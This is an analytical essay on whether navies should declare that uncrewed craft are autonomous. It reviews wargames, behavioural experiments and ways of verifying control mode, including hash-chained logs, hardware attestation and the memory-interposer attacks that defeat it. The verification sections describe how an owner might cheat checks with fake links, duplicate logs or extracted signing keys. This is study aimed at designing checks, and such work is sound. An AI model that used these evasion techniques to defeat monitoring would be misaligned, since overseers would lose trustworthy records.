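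In the scenario Founders Pledge describes, China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in 2030. The United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides have many autonomous craft in the area. The players worked in groups to explore how the crisis might unfold under different rules that China and the United States had agreed beforehand. They included serving and former officials of the US defence and state departments, senior officers, diplomats, academics and staff of leading AI companies. Founders Pledge mentions no Chinese officials, so outsiders presumably had to guess China's reactions, though some players had recently taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts.

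Shugart had drafted three options, which differ in how much they ask of China.

| Option | Terms | What China has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral declaration | The United States applies the 2014 and 2015 memorandums and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea to its own uncrewed craft, perhaps together with allies | Nothing |
| Small amendments | Both countries state that the existing agreements cover uncrewed craft, and follow current international guidance as far as practicable | Accept minor changes of wording |
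| Fuller negotiated terms | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, no blinding of their sensors, radio frequencies for reaching them, areas where they go unarmed, and a way to report one that has "gone rogue" | Negotiate a new package |

In the CNAS report, Shugart recommends taking the three steps in this order. Up to nine other countries that have accepted the code, among them Japan, Australia and the Philippines, would issue matching statements with the opening declaration. In War on the Rocks, he concedes that moving first might make China more suspicious.

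Only the report of a craft that has "gone rogue" is a declaration about control. Everything else in the table governs conduct or weapons and would apply equally to remotely operated and autonomous boats, so the exercise mainly tested rules of the road. According to Founders Pledge, the organisers deliberately treated all uncrewed craft as one category because a rival cannot tell the two kinds apart from a distance.

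The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them or broke them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart told the outlet that the United States would concede little by adopting the rules, because it would probably program its craft to follow them anyway. He added that a public commitment would put pressure on Beijing, and that American craft would at least not add to the confusion.

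The last reason applies well to rules of conduct. Suppose each side's craft make a dangerous move in 1% of encounters, or about 20 moves in total over 1,000 encounters. If the United States halves its own share, the total falls to 15 even if China changes nothing. But a declaration of control mode reduces danger only if the Chinese captain receives it, believes it and responds with more restraint, so the players' case for acting alone does not extend to it.

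### Why the rules might lapse

Shugart draws a less encouraging lesson from the exercise about a full US-China crisis, when either side might set the rules aside. Strategists often picture a crisis as a ladder, with protests on the lower rungs and major war at the top. Uncrewed craft add what Shugart calls a "half-rung". A government that wants to do more than protest without killing anyone can jam, seize or sink a machine, and its rival is under less pressure to retaliate than if people had died.

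The fuller terms would rule out some of these options because they forbid blinding a craft's sensors or disrupting its control links. A government would have to suspend the agreement before using those intermediate options. Shugart's drafts let either side suspend everything except the ban on nuclear weapons at any time.

Suspending the rules would make a rival more likely to expect an attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is preparing one. The rival would suspend the rules 90% of the time if it were preparing an attack, and 30% of the time if it only wanted the freedom to jam drones. After a suspension, the government's estimate would rise from 10% to 25%. A state might therefore do better to write exemptions into the agreement, for instance by allowing jamming in an announced area, than to rely on a right to suspend everything.

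A declaration of control mode might survive a crisis slightly better than a ban on jamming, because a government could still use uncrewed craft as an intermediate step in escalation. The declaration can even help, by confirming that a rival who sinks an uncrewed boat will kill nobody. But a government that had decided to use its uncrewed craft to frighten a rival would have the usual reasons to keep their control mode vague.

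Founders Pledge, whose grant paid for the project, also advised Zukunft Bewahren, a German fund run by Effektiv Spenden, to give $100,000 for the workshop. Founders Pledge's research had recommended studying an autonomous incidents agreement, and CNAS had published the original idea, so the funder and the organiser both began with some sympathy for it. That sympathy makes the favourable conclusion about acting alone weaker evidence, and makes the admission that the rules might fail when they are needed most somewhat stronger evidence.

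### Teams that lose a drone

Other games have compared uncrewed with crewed craft more systematically. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience. Teams of three to five played American planners. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a friendly neighbour, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

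None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If three of the seven teams had been inclined to strike whichever aircraft was involved, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. The result is notable for so few games, but the two versions differed in more than the type of aircraft, since only one included four deaths.

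Lin-Greenberg partly separated the effect of deaths from the effect of having a crew aboard, using a survey of 158 American officers. They read a similar story and chose a response on a five-step scale, from doing nothing to an airstrike on the missile site. Some read that the aircraft was a drone, and others that its pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. On average the officers chose a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived, so deaths cannot explain the whole difference.

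In the recorded discussions, players on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But three of the four teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, and they proposed measures such as a show of force, fighter escorts or a threat of sanctions. Lin-Greenberg adds that restraint might not last if a rival kept shooting drones down, particularly if the country losing them had few.

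*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) described these experiments in January 2019, five months before Iran shot down the American Global Hawk. The United States then held back from bombing Iran, as the drone teams had with Katunia. One correct forecast does not establish a rule, but few wargames are ever tested against a real event.

These games are about the presence of a drone, and the players are on the side that lost it. The destroyer's captain instead has to decide whether to fire on a rival's machine. Lin-Greenberg reports a separate game in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected no retaliation. This supports the worry that declaring a craft empty would mark it as safe to attack.

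The games also do not show the effect of control mode, because remotely operated and autonomous aircraft are both uncrewed. An officer who is little concerned by the loss of either may still care a great deal whether a person or a program sent it.

### Players who use autonomy as a signal

In a RAND wargame reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed the autonomy settings of their forces during the conflict to show resolve and commitment. Sacks recommends using tripwires this way, and the players seem to have thought of it themselves. In the same game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, which supports the worry that what makes such a threat believable also makes it dangerous.

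A control setting can work as a signal only if the other side learns of it. In a tabletop game, a player can announce the setting, and the umpires know whether the announcement is true. At sea, a rival would have little reason to believe the announcement without some way to check it. If everyone in a game believes the announcements, the game will make these signals look more effective than they are.

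RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals meant to calm things down. If both craft in an encounter are autonomous, a truthful message such as "link lost, returning to base" helps only if the receiving software has a rule for it. Two navies would have to agree on both what each message means and what their software does when it receives one.

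*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) compared remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in land combat. It was meant to help armies specify what such vehicles should be able to do, and did not study what an enemy would conclude from knowing which kind it faced. Its method would still be useful for exercises on disclosure, because it brings engineers and soldiers together. Engineers could make sure that a fictional boat fails in the ways real ones do, instead of "going rogue" whenever the scenario calls for it.

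### A weapon that misfires

The largest of these games, reported in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), includes an accident of the kind the advocates worry about. Its 214 players had government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds and formed 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, in which a carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. In a Hoover Institution players' brief (2023), apparently for this game, China rehearses what looks like an invasion of Taiwan before the carrier arrives.

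In the opening move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Each team learned whether the weapon's accuracy was high or low and whether its crew was well or poorly trained. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, causing casualties on the militia vessels. Every team learned that the weapon had not worked as intended, and had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

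Accuracy and training had no detectable effect on the teams' recommendations, but China's attitude did affect them. This suggests that people in a crisis respond more to what the rival seems to want than to technical facts about a weapon. However, the evidence that accuracy and training don't matter is weak. If the 48 teams were divided evenly, each comparison had 24 teams on either side. With groups that small, if 50% of teams with a poor weapon and 70% of those with a good one chose a given action, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about three times in ten.

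The game also provides little evidence about the effect of a "fault" message, because the players belonged to the side whose weapon had misfired and knew that it was a malfunction. The Chinese side would have been unsure of the cause, but nobody played it. Running the same scenario with experts playing the Chinese side would be a much better test. Half the teams could learn only that an American weapon had killed members of the militia, while the other half also received an American message blaming a malfunction.

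### What the label "software" predicts

Lamparth and colleagues ran the same scenario with three OpenAI language models from 2023 and 2024, each simulating whole teams of players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer models were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

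The models' response to instructions is more relevant to the declaration. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. When the researchers added these priorities to the briefing, three models from the same company responded differently. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, GPT-4 became less inclined to hold fire but did not fire more, and GPT-4o changed less than either.

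The contrast between people and software was reversed in a crisis game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in December 2024. In the game, described in the institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), people and an AI each acted as the American National Security Council during a confrontation over Taiwan. The people repeatedly escalated and showed they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and kept the same priorities throughout. This was a single game, so the result may reflect those particular people as much as the AI.

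A rival who learned only that "software is in control" could not tell from these results whether to expect more aggression or less, because that depends on which software it is and what orders it has. Current models are also far more capable than the ones in these games, and few boats use language models to steer. To predict much from the label, a rival would need to have watched that type of boat in many earlier encounters or to have a description of what it does.

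The poor match with human players also limits the use of language models to study declarations. Researchers could easily simulate thousands of destroyer captains and vary the message each one receives. But Lamparth and colleagues found that describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions, so the simulations would probably also understate how much a captain's character affects whether he or she believes a rival. Newer models might do better, but researchers would have to compare them with officers again before relying on them.

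### Knowing or not knowing the rival's algorithms

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the closest thing to an experiment on disclosure between states. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played the leaders of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival over a small ally. The organisers assigned them at random to two rooms. The intelligence briefing in one room described how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces, while in the other the rival's AI capability was unknown. Everything else was identical, including the rival's moves, which the organisers had fixed in advance.

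In the first round each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. The two rooms' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each room mixed several kinds of response. Their discussions differed more. The players who did not know the rival's capability wanted more diplomatic contact and thought the crisis would be more stable if the two sides understood each other's AI. Those who did know still worried that the rival's automated warning systems might misread extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack.

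CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the two countries are already fighting below the nuclear level. If that is right, information about control would be most valuable when Shugart expects the rules to lapse and when jamming makes messages hardest to send. Two rooms of about 15 people are limited evidence for such a precise claim, especially since the players in each room discussed the crisis together and probably influenced one another.

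The players in this game got their information from their own intelligence service, which they had no particular reason to doubt. A declaration would instead come from the rival government, which was threatening their ally, so it might not have reassured the players who wanted clarity about the other side's AI.

### Games since 2025

More recent games have included more capable machines but even less about disclosure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about a "robot insurgency". Participants wanted fast analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The fast analysis is roughly what the destroyer captain's government wants after an incident, a way to find out for itself what was controlling the machines. Founders Pledge is also among the donors RAND lists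 for this work, so one charity has helped fund a good deal of the small literature on such crises.

In 2026 the Atlantic Council ran Aquatic Tiger, a Taiwan game in which the American side had long-range autonomous underwater vehicles. A former senior Pentagon official led the American team, and a former defence intelligence analyst who had specialised in China's military led the Chinese one. Like Lin-Greenberg's game, it tested the effect of the vehicles' presence, specifically what they add in a war. Submarines are also the least likely craft to declare anything.

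Fairly small changes would turn several of these games into tests of a declaration.

| Game | What differed between groups or sides | Change that would test a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS and Hoover, 2023 | The rules agreed before the crisis | During play, some groups receive a rival's report that its boat is out of control |
| Lin-Greenberg | A drone or a crewed aircraft shot down | Katunia blames its missile battery's software |
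| Lamparth and colleagues | The weapon's accuracy, its crew's training, China's attitude | Players take the Chinese side, and only some hear that the weapon malfunctioned |
| CSIS | Knowledge of the rival's AI | The rival announces its AI capability, truthfully or not |
| RAND, 2020 | Autonomy settings that players chose for themselves | Settings stay hidden, and players may lie about them |

### Machines that admit to being machines

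Economists have tested disclosure directly, with strangers playing for small sums. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. In a typical version, both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns nothing and the defector earns 5. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but players who meet repeatedly both do better if they cooperate.

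Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, had people play this game repeatedly with a person or a bot, telling some participants the truth about their partner and misleading others. Participants cooperated more with bots they believed were human than with real people. When they knew they were playing a bot, this advantage disappeared, and it did not return as the bot kept cooperating.

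*Algorithm Exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) found across nine experiments that people cooperated less with an AI partner because they were more willing to take advantage of its cooperation, not because they distrusted it. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would. *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (Karpus et al., 2025) found the same pattern in the United States but not in Japan, where people treated human and AI partners much alike.

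If the finding holds at sea, a navy that declares its boats autonomous might face more harassment. A rival captain may bait such a boat to learn how it reacts, or cross its bow because the software will give way. Suppose a navy's boats pass rival ships 200 times a year, and the rivals harass them in 5% of passes if they think a person is steering and in 15% if they know that software is. Declaring autonomy then leads to 20 extra incidents a year. If a serious clash does as much harm as 500 incidents, the declarations are worth making only if they lower the yearly chance of a clash by more than 4 percentage points.

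In this example, the navy could reduce the disadvantage without hiding anything. It could program the boats to record harassment and report it at the next yearly review, so the other captain would run some risk by exploiting the software. In the laboratory, a bot can punish a player only by defecting in a later round.

Road traffic offers a test with more physical risk. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid a driver in a car-seat costume so that the car seemed to drive itself, and watched 67 people meet it at a crossing and a traffic circle. Pedestrians noticed that nobody seemed to be at the wheel but mostly dealt with the car smoothly. They had trouble when it moved onto the crossing just as they were about to step out. The car's movements mattered more to them than who was driving, much as the officers in the North Atlantic near miss needed to know whether the small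 vessel was about to move.

### Who gets the blame

A "fault" message works partly by shifting blame away from a rival's leaders, but the public may not accept that shift. In a survey experiment, Walsh (2015), *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, asked people who was responsible when a military operation went wrong. They still blamed political and military leaders when the weapon was autonomous, and also blamed its designers and programmers.

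This counts somewhat against Leys's account, in which a malfunction leaves nobody to retaliate against. If the public blames the owner's leaders anyway, the victim's government has less excuse for restraint. But a citizen can hold a minister responsible for a badly tested weapon, as people do after a railway accident, without wanting to retaliate against the minister's country. Walsh's respondents were also judging their own side's operation, and the victims of a rival's weapon may be less receptive to explanations that blame programmers.

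An experiment combining Walsh's question with Lin-Greenberg's five-step scale would settle more of this. Respondents would read that a rival's weapon had killed sailors from their country and that the rival blamed either a person or software. They would then choose a response. The excuse in Leys's scenario works on the public even if leaders disbelieve it, so the study would need both ordinary citizens and officers.

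### From volunteers to a ship's crew

Trained crews differ from laboratory volunteers in ways that could strengthen or weaken these effects. A captain has standing orders, a duty to protect the ship and a team that identifies contacts by drill. If captains are ordered to fire on any boat that comes within a set distance, a declaration will change nothing unless someone rewrites the orders. A captain who guesses wrong may also lose the ship, whereas a volunteer in a prisoner's dilemma loses only a few points and can experiment. Captains are therefore likely to give an unverified message less weight while the boat is still approaching.

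The laboratory results probably carry over better after the danger has passed, because a captain whose pursuer has turned away no longer has to act in seconds. Both the officers in Lin-Greenberg's study and the volunteers in the cooperation games cared less about harm to a machine. A declaration of autonomy might therefore make the captain less angry at the rival's government but readier to shoot the boat. It is still unclear which effect is stronger, and neither kind of study can settle it, because Lin-Greenberg varied whether anyone was on board and the cooperation games varied who was deciding.

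A direct test would keep the boat uncrewed in every version and change only the message. One group of officers would hear nothing, another would hear "software fault", and a third would hear that a person was steering. Each officer would decide whether to disable the boat as it left. If 60% would disable it without a message and 40% with one, about 95 officers per group, or about 285 in all, would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. A sample the size of Lin-Greenberg's survey, 158 officers in two groups, could detect a difference of about 22 points.

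The harder part would be making officers doubt the message as much as they would in a real encounter at sea. Officers in a survey tend to accept the scenario as written, so a single "fault" message would probably persuade them more than it should. The organisers could run ten encounters in a row, reveal after each whether the message was true, and vary the share of false messages between groups. They would then see how many false messages it takes before officers stop believing the sender, and whether a run of true ones restores their trust.

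## Checking whether a declaration is true

The organisers of an exercise can tell officers after each encounter whether the rival's message was true. Nobody does that at sea, so navies that wanted to rely on each other's declarations would need a way to check them. Shugart argues in his CNAS report that states that distrust each other should concentrate on what each can verify. Where they cannot check, each will suspect the other of cheating, sometimes wrongly. He lists whether a craft is remotely operated or autonomous first among the facts that a rival cannot readily verify.

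### What a rival can see from outside

| Fact about an uncrewed craft | Can a rival check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons it carries | For some types | By eye |
| Position, speed and movements | Yes, once detected | Radar and cameras |
| Conduct in routine encounters | Yes | Comparison with the agreed rules |
| Markings, lights and broadcasts | Yes | By eye, or by comparing a broadcast with radar |
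| How many are in an area | Not readily | Small craft are easy to hide |
| Who owns and runs it | Not readily | Several countries buy the same types, and companies run some for navies |
| How it will respond to an attack | Not readily | The answer lies in its program or its operators' training |
| Whether it is remotely operated or autonomous | Not readily | The difference is mostly software |

Markings are of limited help in checking a declaration. The destroyer's captain can confirm that the boat is showing a lamp, and that the position it broadcasts matches the radar. But if the lamp means "a person controls the weapon", seeing it doesn't confirm that a person does.

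In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre propose rules about visible conduct instead. Such rules are nearly enough for the captain while the boat obeys them, but they help much less once it has broken one. If the boat must stay 1,000 metres away and it came to 300, both governments can agree that it broke the rule and still disagree about whether anyone intended it.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that navies could use the type of craft as a signal. Governments already do this with aircraft, since some can carry nuclear weapons and others cannot. A navy could likewise say that one class of boat never attacks on its own, and a rival could recognise the class by its shape. But software may be the only difference between that class and one that does attack on its own. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that turning a remotely operated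 weapon into an autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a software switch. A rival can therefore check a promise about a class of boat mainly where the hardware enforces it, as with a class that has no weapon mount.

### Timing, radio calls and control links

A person steering a boat through a satellite in a high, fixed orbit needs at least about three-quarters of a second to respond to an obstacle. The picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, a simple human reaction takes about as long, and so does sending the command back. If the boat begins to swerve within half a second of meeting the obstacle, it must be steering itself, at least at that moment. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) lists reactions that seem too fast among the signs of an autonomous weapon, along with a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its owner could plausibly have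 operators for.

A swerve too fast for a remote operator can be a sign that a boat is autonomous, but a slow swerve doesn't prove that a person is in control, because a programmer can add a delay. Control signals sent through satellites in low orbit are delayed by only a few hundredths of a second, which narrows the difference in reaction time between a remote operator and a program. A ship's radar typically updates every two or three seconds, so the destroyer would need good cameras to measure the swerve. Even a fast swerve shows only that collision avoidance is automatic, and a remotely operated boat may have that too, much as a car with a human driver can have automatic brakes.

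The destroyer could learn more by provoking the boat repeatedly. If the boat turns away within five metres of the 400-metre mark on each of ten passes, software is probably steering. However, an operator with an alarm set at 400 metres might produce a similar pattern, and a navy that knew about the test could make its software less regular. The passes would also give a rival information about the boat's programming or its operators' training, which Shugart's report calls "stimulative intelligence". Checking declarations this way would cause many of the encounters that declarations are supposed to make safer.

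A radio challenge is a gentler test. Shugart wants uncrewed craft to have published working frequencies, where feasible, so that crewed ships can reach them. A fluent answer no longer shows that a person gave it, but two navies could use a stricter challenge. The destroyer would send a new random number, the boat would relay it to its control station ashore, and a device there would sign it with a secret key and return it. A correct reply within a few seconds would be fair evidence that the boat was in contact with its station, although the rival could not rule out that the owner had put a copy of the key on the boat. Even a genuine reply would show only that the link worked, because the person at the station could be asleep.

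Silence is also hard to interpret, because the link may have failed, the boat may lack the equipment, or its owner may have decided not to answer.

The destroyer could instead listen for the control link. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, accepts that outsiders may infer autonomy if a craft has neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator. Finding a link doesn't rule out autonomy, because an autonomous boat may send its owner video and position reports all day. The owner could also transmit meaningless encrypted signals to pretend that someone was steering. The destroyer could easily miss a link if the antenna points a narrow beam at a satellite. Even a successful test hurts the owner, because a rival that finds the link knows which frequency to jam.

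### Inspecting the boat

Inspectors are good at finding physical objects. Altmann points out that a ban on all armed uncrewed craft would be fairly easy to check, since bomb bays, guns and the mounting points under a wing are visible. Too many countries own armed drones for such a ban to be realistic, but inspectors could still confirm a narrower declaration, such as one that a class of patrol boat is unarmed.

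Gubrud reports the usual objection that no state would let foreigners read its weapons' code, and adds that even well-documented code is hard to interpret and that a state trying to cheat could obscure or encrypt it. Suppose a navy did allow an inspection, and the inspectors correctly found that the boat could not attack on its own. Altmann notes that the owner could upload a different version soon after they left. Inspecting code therefore exposes the most valuable secrets and shows only what the boat could do on the day of the inspection.

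Gubrud and Altmann think that preparations for using autonomous weapons would be harder to hide than the code, because a militarily useful weapon needs extensive trials in autonomous mode, which foreign intelligence services might notice. Evidence of such trials could undermine a blanket statement such as "we have no autonomous weapons". It wouldn't help check a declaration that a particular boat was under human control at 02:12 on a particular night if the navy openly has both autonomous and human-controlled boats.

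### A record the owner cannot rewrite

Gubrud and Altmann belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. They concluded that nobody can verify in advance that a weapon has no autonomous option, so they proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled a given attack. Their method depends on a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash.

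A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and even the slightest change to the file produces a very different one. Under a common method called SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A SHA-256 fingerprint has 64 characters whether the file is one word or an hour of video, so nobody can rebuild the video from it. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Someone who holds only the fingerprint can therefore recognise the original file when they see it later.

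The system was designed for attacks, but when a boat is being steered, the dangerous act may be a long approach without a shot. To cover steering, the control station could publish fingerprints at regular intervals, for example while the twelve-metre boat approaches the destroyer between 02:04 and 02:16.

1. In each minute, the station records every command it sends, the pictures the operator sees, who is at the console and whether the link is working.
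2. At the end of the minute, the station adds a long random number to the record and calculates the fingerprint of the two together.
3. Every ten minutes, it combines the latest ten fingerprints with the last one it published, and calculates a single new fingerprint. It sends this to the rival navy and to a third party, and keeps the records.
4. After the incident, the rival asks for the twelve minutes from 02:04 to 02:16.
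5. The owner hands over those twelve records with their random numbers. For the other eight minutes between 02:00 and 02:20, it hands over only the fingerprints.
6. The rival calculates the fingerprints of the twelve records, combines them with the other eight, and compares the results with the two fingerprints it received at 02:10 and 02:20.

If both match, nobody has altered the twelve records since the owner published the fingerprints. If an officer had later replaced "turn towards the ship" with "no command sent", the fingerprint for that minute would have changed, and so would the published one. The rival learns nothing about the eight minutes it did not ask for. Without the random numbers, it might guess the record of an uneventful minute, such as one with no commands and a dark screen, and test the guess against the fingerprint.

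Each published fingerprint includes the one before it, so the owner can't quietly remove or insert ten minutes of records. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a framework that uses such a chain to record each update to a language model, including any further training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same arrangement for AI data centres. Devices on every cable into a building would fingerprint the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint.

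A SHA-256 fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so one boat publishing a fingerprint every ten minutes would send only 4,608 bytes a day. The interval matters more than the amount of data, because the owner can still change the record of 02:11 until the fingerprint goes out at 02:20. Nine minutes is enough time to delete a command, though not to invent a convincing video. Publishing every minute would leave the owner a minute at most to make changes, and would take about 46,000 bytes a day.

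An owner could also keep two sets of records, publish fingerprints of both, and later reveal whichever set suited it. To prevent this, the navies would have to agree that each craft has exactly one fingerprint for each interval, which means registering every craft. Gubrud and Altmann want to register all remotely operated weapons for their scheme. If stations published only while their boats were at sea, the rival could count those boats. Publishing for every registered boat all the time, including those in harbour, would reveal only the size of the fleet.

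Gubrud and Altmann propose a second recorder on the weapon. They call it a "glass box" because its design is public, unlike that of an aircraft's black box. When an operator orders a shot, the console makes a time-stamped fingerprint of the record and sends it to the weapon, which stores it. If the stamp is 02:12:31, the command could have caused a shot at 02:12:33 but not one at 02:12:30. The stored fingerprint also shows that the weapon was in contact with that console. A weapon that destroys itself can't return its recorder, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the attack.

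Checking is harder when the link is lost, which is also when a declaration would be most useful. The boat can keep its own record, but the station can't publish fingerprints of data it hasn't received, and the owner could rewrite the whole record once the boat is back in harbour. One remedy is for the boat to broadcast its fingerprints to anyone nearby. A fingerprint and its two-byte label take up 34 of the 68 bytes an AIS message can hold. The destroyer would collect one a minute during the approach, without an intermediary, but it would lose this evidence if it were jamming the AIS channel.

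### What a matching record leaves open

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that a log entry is true. If an officer types a false entry at 02:05, the fingerprint published at 02:10 will still match it. Software could also generate the steering commands while the station logged them under an officer's name. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They would add video of the operator's hands on the controls, and physical keys that operators and commanders must guard and use. These measures make forgery more laborious, but AI can now produce convincing video, and officers can lend each other keys.

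Some false entries would contradict what the rival already knows. The destroyer has its own radar track, so the course and speed in the owner's log must match it. If the owner blames jamming at 02:08, the destroyer's crew will know whether they were jamming then. A forger would have to get such details right within minutes, before learning what the destroyer had recorded.

Even an accurate record cannot show that the operator exercised judgement. If the operator approved an attack 0.8 seconds after the picture appeared, the rival could conclude that the operator approves everything out of habit. A pause of twenty seconds would look better, but the operator might have been distracted rather than thinking carefully.

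The scheme also makes it easier to support the claim "a person was in control" than "it was a fault", which is the claim that worried the advocates of declarations. It was designed to confirm human control, and the owner can show that with a command, a time and a face. A government that blames software has to show that nobody gave an order. A log without commands is weak evidence of that, because somebody could have sent the order by a route that the log didn't cover. Cankaya and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by fingerprinting every cable into a physically guarded building. Nobody can do that for a boat, which will accept a radio signal from any transmitter with the right codes.

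Random checks would make lying riskier without settling any single case. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one in a thousand. Navies would accept a much less sensitive check. If a tenth of a navy's records contradicted its declarations, 22 random requests would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. But if an honest navy accidentally loses one record in a hundred, the same 22 requests have about a 20% chance of hitting a gap that looks like cheating. The navies would therefore have to agree in advance to allow some failures, since even incomplete checking can deter lies only if it seldom accuses honest navies.

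An article in War on the Rocks about AI agreements suggests asking what a check must observe, who has to reveal it, what else leaks, and whether the answer comes soon enough to be useful. A released record would show how well the boat's cameras see at night and how its operators respond to a destroyer, so the owner would prefer a third party to examine it in private. Timing is the bigger problem. Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year, so that the data no longer matters to the fighting. That delay suits a court or a treaty body, but a government deciding whether to retaliate needs an answer within days. The owner could release the record early to calm a crisis, and might well do so if the record was favourable.

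Altmann notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, so they would only need to add the fingerprinting software and the boxes, at negligible cost. Gubrud and Altmann called their proposal a conceptual sketch, and in 2024 Altmann still listed development, testing and a systematic study of cheating as work for others to take up.

### Hardware that attests its software

Some processors can report which program they are running, through a process engineers call remote attestation. When the machine starts, a protected part of the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. On a boat, this could show that the recorder was running the agreed public software, which would make false entries harder to produce.

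Attestation would help less with the steering program. It proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct", according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one maker's version. A single program may handle both remote and autonomous steering, in which case its fingerprint would not show which mode was in use. To know what the program does, the rival would have to read it, which brings back the objection to inspecting code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar judgement about AI data centres, that detailed checks of what a customer is running are not yet possible "without directly observing customer code or data".

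A government that blamed its software might support its claim better with certificates of individual outputs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates showing that a particular AI model produced a given output from given inputs, and reports that developers have released a limited version. Such a certificate could establish that the steering program, given the camera images and patrol plan, issued the command to turn towards the destroyer. That would be much better evidence of a fault than an empty command log, but it would not rule out that somebody had written the patrol plan to produce the approach.

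Custody is a more serious weakness, because someone with physical access to the computer can attack it. In 2025 researchers extracted secrets from processors of this type by placing a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains how two such attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, exploit a shortcut in how the chips scramble memory. The same data stored in the same place always looks the same when scrambled, so an attacker who watches for long enough can work out what it is. A real fix requires redesigning part of the processor.

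That October, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, and Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protection doesn't cover physical attacks of this kind. That position is defensible for a data centre, where guards keep strangers away from the machines. But a navy that a rival suspects of cheating owns the boat, keeps it in its own harbour and employs the engineers who open it up. If those engineers extract the signing key, the navy can attest to software that the boat isn't running.

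Seals and tamper-evident casings could narrow this gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but adds that they only help to detect tampering, so an agreement also needs a way to punish it. Inspectors would have to visit the boats to check the seals, and salt water or hard docking might accidentally break some.

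The two governments would also have to agree on whose chip to use. A Chinese admiral has little reason to trust a key that an American company installed, and vice versa. Building a chip together may not help, because Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concludes no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

Their own design avoids any processor that both sides must trust. The auditor's equipment calculates the fingerprints, and an ordinary glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything that leaves, so the owner can confirm that only fingerprints are going out. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Two navies could fit something like this to a control station, since it is a building with cables, but they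 would still have to rely on the boat's own recorder for what happened on board.

### Chinese objections to verification

Shugart's report summarises Chinese thinking on verification, drawing on *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao 2022), a review of public sources. Chinese officials and experts tend to believe that verification favours the stronger side, and some think the United States abused it during the Cold War to open up Soviet society. They prefer multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. They also tend to regard trust between governments as a condition for verification, while Western governments usually hope that verification will produce trust.

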